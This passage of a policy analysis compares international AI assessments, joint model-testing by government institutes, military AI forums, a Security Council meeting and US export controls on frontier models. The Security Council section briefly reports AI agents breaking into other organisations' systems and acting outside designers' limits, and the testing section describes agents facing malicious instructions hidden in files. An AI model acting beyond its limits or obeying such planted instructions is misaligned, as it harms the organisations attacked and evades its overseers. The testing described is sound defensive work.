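| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members with two co-chairs |
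| Government influence | Governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members, but the UN does not review their findings |
| Speed | Second edition in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026, using data up to May, with briefs between annual reports |
| Main readers | Officials who deal with frontier AI | All 193 member states and the public |

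The panel's power to issue briefs is an advantage. It published its account of the Hugging Face incident within months, whereas a yearly report might have reached governments long after they had decided how to respond.

The International AI Safety Report is more detailed than the UN panel's report. It devotes several pages to each risk, explains how researchers measured it and lists what nobody yet knows. The UN panel had to cover topics from crop forecasts to deepfakes in a much shorter report, which often gives a risk only a few lines.

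### The case for a single assessment

A critic could reasonably ask why governments need both, since the two groups review much the same research and each takes up the time of scientists who could be doing new work. Besides Bengio, the groups also share the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

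This overlap weakens the argument that each assessment is a check on the other. The UN panel also cites the International AI Safety Report as its source for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. A minister who reads the same warning in both should not treat it as two independent opinions.

The United Nations replies that the panel fills a gap because it is permanent and global, unlike one-off reports. That is a little unfair to the International AI Safety Report, which has already had two editions. A stronger reply is that the panel and the report serve different readers. A health ministry in a poor country may want to know whether an AI tool works in local languages and is usable by its nurses, while a biosecurity official in London or Tokyo needs to know which kinds of laboratory help a model can give. Few people would want both in one document, and a panel that answers to 193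 states would probably cut the biosecurity material first.

The two groups can still correct each other to some extent, because they have mostly different members and work under different rules. Bengio and colleagues do not need 40 people from 37 countries to agree on a finding, so they can go further into disputed evidence. The UN panel includes people who study human rights, farming and economics, who may notice harms that frontier AI specialists overlook. With two assessments, governments would also still have one if the other lost its funding or political support.

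Merging the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel looks like a bad idea for allied security. It would save some effort, but a combined assessment under resolution 79/325 would have to leave out military AI and could cover weapons and cyberattacks in less detail.

### Cyberattacks in both assessments

Both groups cover how AI helps people to carry out cyberattacks, and their accounts differ more than their shared chair might suggest.

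Bengio and colleagues divided a cyberattack into stages, from choosing a target to stealing data or destroying systems, and asked what AI adds at each one. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI, especially to find software flaws and write malicious code. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

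Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about AI's effect on actual cyberattacks. They knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, though in November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. They thought AI had very probably contributed to a rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money, but its contribution to data theft and ransomware seemed limited. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

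The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote several months later and concentrated on what the newest models can do. In a two-page box, it describes how Anthropic's Mythos and similar models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

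The panel drew most of these examples from Anthropic and Mozilla, which had an interest in making their work look good. The panel warns elsewhere that outsiders depend on what developers choose to share. Still, Mozilla's bug fixes are hard to dismiss because they are changes to software people use every day.

Bengio and colleagues worried that broad restrictions on AI could hurt defenders, who need the same abilities to find and fix flaws. The panel was more concerned with who could use the strongest models, since developers had given access only to selected organisations and companies. It thought that decisions about access were increasingly a matter of international policy, especially for developing countries.

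A security official would need both reports. Reading only the February report would have led them to underestimate how quickly AI was getting better at finding flaws, while the July report includes little about which attacks AI was making more common.

### What allied planners can use

Intelligence agencies have information that neither group of scientists can see. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns states' use of AI. A public assessment also doesn't help identify which hostile group is currently using which model.

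Scientific assessment can still help planners interpret the intelligence they have. For example, an ally's intelligence service might learn that a small extremist group has been asking an AI model about viruses. The service knows who the people are, but it may not know how much such a model helps a beginner. Published studies give it a starting point for judging the threat, though they are small and quickly go out of date.

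Officials can also share public assessments with Singapore, a parliamentary committee or a bank without revealing a secret source, and can cite them when explaining why they want to restrict a model. China would find it harder to dismiss these assessments as American propaganda because it nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and has two nationals on the UN panel.

The scientific assessments also give allies something to compare with American intelligence. The findings Washington shares under Trump's 2026 memorandum may cover threats to American competitiveness, and an ally could use the scientific evidence to tell which threats endanger its own people and which endanger American sales.

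Allied governments could write a shared classified supplement to the International AI Safety Report. Their analysts would add what they know about particular states and groups to its chapters on cyberattacks and weapons, and mark where classified evidence contradicts the public research. The supplement would not need a new forum, though governments would have to agree on who could read it. It would also depend heavily on American intelligence, but the United States is not on the report's list of nominating governments and voted against the UN panel's members.

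## Joint testing by government institutes

Scientists can only assess models that somebody has already studied, so governments also need to test new ones. In May 2024, the eleven participants in the Seoul leaders' session agreed to connect the institutes that several of them had set up to run such tests.

The Seoul Statement of Intent, which the UK government published, calls the network a "shared ambition" but does not name the "key partners" who would belong to it, set a date or promise any money. It also says that cooperation should involve "reciprocity", so a government that shares its test results can expect other governments' results in return.

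### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the summit. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted it, and the United States became the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but they did not join in their own right. Kenya joined without having signed. Of the nine members besides the United States, six have a defence treaty with it.

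In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four priorities: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members said they might run joint tests and share results from their national tests. They attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each priority, so no institute has to share anything.

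### The network changes its name

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It no longer included the word "safety", which the G7 had dropped from its stock phrase that year.

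The United States changed how it described the network more than Britain did. At the founding meeting, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", as TIME reported. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that the institute's purpose in the network is to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States stayed in the network, a commitment it did not make to the UN's Scientific Panel, but it now treats membership partly as a way to advance its own interests.

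In 2026 the network worked mostly on evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the members published in February. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

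In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, intended for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that further guides will pay particular attention to AI agents. This work makes it easier for allies to understand each other's test reports, but does not oblige them to share those reports.

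### Why the British and American institutes have new names

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. He also said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. The institute had already tested for weapons and cyber risks, so the change was partly one of emphasis. The change probably also helped relations with Washington after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris.

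The US institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the center to work on the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. A State Department cable extended the term to diplomats' emails, speeches and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*), so the second renaming seems to have had little to do with the center's work.

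The British institute, part of the science and technology ministry, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The American center also assesses new models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The American center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

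Its staff also now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, so an ally may find that an American warning reaches the president faster than before, but that political staff have more say over whether it goes any further.

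The White House has its own scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not published the scheme by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so allies could not use public sources to compare the scheme with their own tests.

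### The first joint exercise: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, mainly to see whether they would get the same result. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says some of these tests were probably too easy for the model.

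The institutes' results differed at first. In mathematics, Singapore's score for the model was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and found that their software extracted final answers in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American score and to Britain's 94.8%.

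The gap in reading comprehension scores had a different cause. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American testers had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. None of the three had made a mistake, but a model looks more capable when testers work harder to bring out its abilities.

A gap like the one in reading comprehension could matter a great deal in a security test. If two allies agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on a test of hacking skill, one government could restrict a model that the other let through. Allies who want to act on the same threshold also need to agree on how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities.

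### The second and third exercises

The second exercise, published in February 2025, covered ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on that list. Singapore ran the tests in every language, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). People at each institute then read the answers in their own languages and compared their judgements with an AI model's.

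The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested AI agents and was published in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by Britain. In the first strand, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests that carried a risk, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

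The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Models had done much better in the second exercise, which involved only conversation. The best results there were around 99%, and even the weakest category beat the best results for agents. Scores were only slightly higher in English overall, and no higher in some of the breakdowns.

An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean that it did something dangerous the other 77% of the time. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong at the execution stage. Each result comes from a single run.

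The institutes had trouble agreeing on what counted as safe. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

The exercises provide only limited evidence that different countries can reach the same result independently. Singapore ran the main tests in the second exercise and in the fraud and leaks strand of the third, though France and South Korea added variations. In the cybersecurity strand, three members ran the tests, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The first exercise, in which three institutes tested one model, is still the clearest comparison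 of separate runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study that recorded each institute's role, found no joint exercise published by the network since July 2025.

### Agreements between pairs of governments

Some of the closest joint work takes place outside the network. In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety testing and planned joint tests and staff exchanges. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The network as a whole has not done this in any published exercise.

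The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, adding that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also affected the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

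Washington soon dropped the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The models launched on 22 September were already public when it ended, so the British could no longer test them before release.

Canada and Britain renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and cooperation on security standards. The two governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they do not promise them. The most useful part for security is a plan to share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five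 Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades.

Two institutes can also work together without an alliance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer service tasks. They had noticed this problem in the network's third exercise, and the work required little political trust.

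### Four kinds of result

When governments promise to "share results", they could mean any of four things, which carry very different risks.

| What an institute shares | Example | Who could receive it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How to set up and score a hacking test | Any network member, and often the public | Some test material could help attackers |
| Unclassified findings | A model can complete some expert hacking tasks | Any network member | The developer's commercial secrets |
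| Classified findings | Which flaws in a power grid the model exploited | Governments with a secure channel and an agreement to use it | Many network members are outside the main channels |
| Access to the model | Permission to run it before release | Institutes that the developer accepts | Consent from the developer and, in practice, Washington |

Canada's institute recommends openness about methods and unclassified findings, with some exceptions. In a paper for the network in July 2026, it argued that evaluators should explain what they tested and how, but withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, along with anything that would help people get around a model's safeguards.

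Classified findings are harder to share because only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. Britain would need separate agreements to send secret test results to France, Japan or South Korea.

An ally that receives only a finding has to trust the institute that produced it. If the ally also has access to the model, it can check the finding and run its own tests, for instance on software that only its power companies use.

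### If an institute finds a dangerous cyber capability

The British institute might test an unreleased American model with the developer's permission and discover that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in control software that power companies use in Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States.

The institute would tell the developer first, because the developer can delay the release or add safeguards, though Britain cannot order it to do either. As part of a ministry, the institute can also inform ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. It can reach the US government through its working links with CAISSI and the 2024 memorandum.

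Under the October partnership, Britain could next discuss the risk with Canada's institute and send it the sensitive details through Five Eyes channels. The published statement does not require this or set a deadline.

Japan is the most difficult case. It is in the network, and the founding mission statement allows members to share results from national tests "as appropriate". That would cover a general warning about the model, but the statement does not provide a secure channel for the details of the flaws. Britain would have to use whatever intelligence arrangements it has with Japan.

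British officials could hesitate for several reasons. The institute will probably have promised to protect the developer's confidential information, and a developer that felt betrayed could refuse to share its next model. Washington might also object, and after September the institute has good reason to avoid a quarrel. Caution is also sound on security grounds, because an unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it.

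The National Cyber Security Centre could avoid much of this problem by telling its Japanese counterpart and the software's maker that the control system needs an urgent repair, without saying that a model found the flaw. Japan's power companies would be safer, but the Japanese government would still not know that such a model was coming.

The warning would need to arrive within months. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Criminals could soon be using a comparable model, whatever the developer decided about releasing its own.

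If the American center made the discovery instead, Britain and Japan would be in a weaker position. The public text of Trump's security memorandum contains no duty to warn allies about dangerous American models, and in September the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models. Any government would want to protect its own country first, but allies often run the same software, so each week of delay leaves their systems exposed to a danger Washington already knows about.

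### Consent and staff

A system like this arguably works only while companies and Washington allow it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The institute is not asking for that power either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help industry improve standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

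Voluntary testing has still achieved a good deal. Companies gave the British institute early access for years though no law required it, and the institute found weaknesses. A British law might not have prevented the September interruption, since the pressure on the companies came from their own government. Institutes can also test open-weight models without permission, which becomes more useful as those models get closer to the frontier.

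The shortage of staff may be harder to fix. Few people can run advanced cyber tests safely, and most of them could earn more at an AI company. Even Britain's AI Security Institute had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August 2026, and it resumed most of its testing only at the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). For part of that month, Britain lacked both its usual access to new American models and its full testing programme. An ally that relied on British findings would have had no obvious substitute.

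Smaller institutes can help with some of the work. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and native speakers caught problems that English-speaking testers would have missed. But smaller institutes cannot easily replace a large cyber team. For the most dangerous capabilities, most allies will depend on British and American tests for some time, so they have a strong interest in how quickly those two countries share their findings. Washington could address its own concern and theirs by limiting how long its first review may take, after which allied institutes could start their tests.

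## Military AI and the limits of the civilian forums

Allied institutes test what a terrorist or criminal could do with a frontier model, but the four forums' main AI texts hardly cover how an army uses the same model. Governments discuss military use in other groups, with different members and rules.

### Where the texts leave out armed forces

The General Assembly explicitly limited resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 to non-military AI. The definition in resolution 78/265 covers a system's whole life, from design and testing to sale, use and retirement, so it includes a hospital's diagnostic tool at every stage but never a missile's guidance software. The Assembly did not say whether a commercial product is still covered once it is used in a command post.

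In September 2024, world leaders had already separated military from civilian AI in the Pact for the Future, which Just Security describes as non-binding. They backed further work on an instrument against lethal autonomous weapons and said the UN would keep assessing the risks of military AI. They left civilian AI to the Pact's annex, the Global Digital Compact.

The Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration contain no such exclusion, but they set no rules for armed forces. The G7 addressed its code to any organisation that develops advanced AI, including public bodies, so a defence ministry that trained its own model could in principle adopt it. The Seoul ministers' warning about chemical and biological weapons comes closest to military matters, but it concerns non-state groups, not states' own weapons programmes.

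Binding law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence.

### Why the drafters left it out

The drafters did not explain in the texts why they excluded military AI, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. The United States, China and Russia are all building AI for their armed forces, so a paragraph on targeting in resolution 78/265 would probably have forced a vote. It would also have distracted from what most developing countries wanted, which was access to the technology.

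The UN already had forums for weapons too. The General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament, and governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Governments send different people to these meetings than to the civilian ones. Diplomats who negotiate on digital development usually have no authority to make commitments for a defence ministry, and defence ministries are reluctant to reveal what their systems can do.

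Leaving out military AI made broad agreement possible, and China and the United States probably would not both have signed at Bletchley otherwise. The drawback is that the exclusion depends on who uses a system, while companies increasingly sell the same models to offices, hospitals and armies.

### The American declaration and the military summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. States that endorse it promise to use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They also promise to give each system a well-defined purpose, test it for that purpose and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They agree to train users to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other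 evidence. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

Fifty-six states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. The State Department's list of endorsers reached 58 the following month and does not seem to have grown since. It includes all ten countries that agreed the Seoul Declaration, and so covers the main American allies in both Europe and Asia, but it does not include China, India or Russia.

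The REAIM summits started with broader support but have lost some of it. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague. A similar number backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text on the day. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea, but the United States and China declined.

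The signatories at A Coruña affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and supported testing, training and clear chains of command. Three years earlier, the United States had asked other states to accept much the same ideas. Its refusal to sign at A Coruña probably had more to do with the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI than with the content of the text.

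The administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the 2023 declaration, but its policy puts more weight on speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions.

### UN votes and the Geneva talks

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, also raised military AI in the General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law, including the law of war, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later the Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The programme is modest, but it lets the many states outside REAIM take part.

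The talks on lethal autonomous weapons are older and narrower. These weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. The talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has about 130 parties and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Government experts have been drafting rules that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and would require human judgement and control over the rest.

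The experts work by consensus, so one government can block a result. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding treaty by 2026. The experts' mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, but governments have not concluded a treaty.

The General Assembly has pressed the experts to work faster. In December 2025 it adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, North Korea and Israel, among others. Most American allies voted in favour.

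### NATO's strategy

NATO is the only defence alliance among these groups. Its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, and the alliance revised it in July 2024, partly to account for generative AI. The members agreed on six principles for the systems they develop and use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Governability means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

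The principles are about as general as those in the American declaration. NATO is better placed to put them into practice because it has permanent staff, secure networks and long experience of writing technical standards for equipment that members use together. But Japan, South Korea and Australia are not members, so they would need separate arrangements to take part.

Pairs of allies can also go further on their own. In September 2026 Britain fired an American torpedo from a British-made undersea drone, according to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two navies that share weapons like this need much more detailed rules than any of the public texts contain.

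| Track | Who can take part | Main rule | Support | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | A human chain of command, with testing and training | 58 states (November 2024) | Launched it |
| REAIM summits | Invited states | Humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI | 35 signatories (February 2026) | Did not sign in 2026 |
| Resolution 79/239 | All UN members | International law applies to military AI | 159 votes (December 2024) | Voted in favour |
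| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | About 130 treaty parties | None agreed; draft bans and limits | 164 votes for the Assembly's resolution (December 2025) | Voted against that resolution |
| NATO's AI strategy | NATO members | Six principles of responsible use | 32 members | Member |

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council, unlike the UN's civilian AI bodies, can discuss armed force. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened a second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised a high-level debate in September 2025. Its announced subject included weapons that use AI and systems that help commanders make decisions, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses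 the Promise and Perils of AI* points out that governments did not consider the military side of AI at the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day.

France called a UN Security Council meeting for 23 September 2026, during its presidency of the Council. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that it was the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, AI agents built by American companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained that he called the meeting because models had acted outside the limits their designers set, even though the companies had promised to make them more secure. He also thought it would be naive to assume that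 governments knew of every incident.

The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, so France needed to explain why a commercial product was the Council's business. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. On that reasoning, AI falls within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

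Resolution 1540, which the ministers at Seoul cited, is a good precedent for the argument, because the Council was responding to a general danger rather than to a particular war. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes a broader claim by Liberia's ambassador at the September meeting, that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is the Council's concern.

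### What governments said, and what came of it

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, repeated that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said countries should instead build up their own ability to understand and use the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

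China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned major powers against using AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called the technology a shared asset for humanity. China also wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies.

Britain was closer to France than to the United States. Its foreign secretary said governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and get better at preventing accidents. The minister added that people would enjoy the real benefits of AI only once regulation was in place, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for China's state news agency. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide how. On that point Russia was closer to the United States than Britain or France was.

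Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the outside speakers' more specific proposals. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

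Amodei's idea is probably the easiest for the Council to take up, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. A new agreement could add duties to test models for biological weapons risks and share the results.

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or a joint statement. A binding decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States has a veto, and after Kratsios's speech it seems very unlikely to let the Council regulate American companies. Barrot called the meeting the first step in an effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". That seems optimistic, as the Council had already been discussing AI for three years.

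Members may agree more easily on how the UN itself uses AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* gives the example of peacekeepers using AI-enhanced surveillance to protect civilians. The Council also held an informal dialogue with a more practical focus three weeks before the French meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

### A commercial model in a targeting system

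The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to separate civilian from military AI. American forces used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets and plan strikes. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

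The cause remains in dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Claude may therefore have had nothing to do with the strike on the school, and people might have made the same mistake with older software.

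Whatever the Pentagon finds, the case can be used to check which promises apply to such a model at each stage of its life.

The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code both cover Anthropic's development of Claude, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the security of the model weights. Neither requires the company to test whether Claude, when given old intelligence, can tell that a military building has become a school.

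The Seoul thresholds concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A critic could argue that the G7's warning against releasing systems that pose substantial risks covers some sales to armed forces, but the G7 set up no procedure for deciding whether it does.

The contract between the company and the military matters more here. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, allowing months to phase them out. Anthropic's restrictions would not have ruled out Maven as long as a person approved each strike.

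Once officers use the model to plan attacks, the law of war applies instead of the UN's civilian resolutions. It is binding, and it requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets and do everything feasible to verify what they are about to hit. The United States has also promised in its Political Declaration to train people against automation bias and to test systems for their intended purpose. If the reports of over-reliance on AI are right, that promise is the most relevant one to Minab.

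The other military tracks add little. The United States did not sign the text at A Coruña. The Geneva experts focus on weapons that act without a person's approval, and Maven's defenders can say that a person approved every strike. NATO's principles cover members' own systems, but NATO was not fighting this war and has no procedure for punishing a member that ignores them.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because none of the public promises specifies a minimum time for checking a target or how recent the intelligence must be. An officer with only a few seconds to approve a strike would still count as a human in the chain of command. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, although this does not prove that anyone rushed, since many officers work at the same time and planners choose some targets long before a war.

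Other allies have a direct interest in what went wrong, because NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. Officers from several countries may rely on software much like the system used over Iran. They would want to know whether the school was in an out-of-date database, whether the software ranked it as a target, and whether anyone saw a warning. None of the forums gives them a right to that information.

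NATO is the best place to raise the question because its members have secure channels for discussing the answer, and the principle of traceability gives them a reason to want one. As Palantir's customers, they could also require the company to record what each AI component recommended, which intelligence it used and how old that intelligence was. Japan, South Korea and Australia could put the same terms in their own contracts for military AI.

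## Model access, incident warnings and export controls among allies

Allies can put safeguards into a contract for an American AI model only if the US government lets the developer sell to them. In June 2026 it cut off two models without notice, and allied users lost access along with everyone else.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models so far, on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Three days later the US government used export controls to bar non-Americans from using them. It cited a national security concern but did not specify it.

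The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country.

Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers, including Americans. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that the order forced the company to do so, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic told customers it did not think the government's concern justified such steps.

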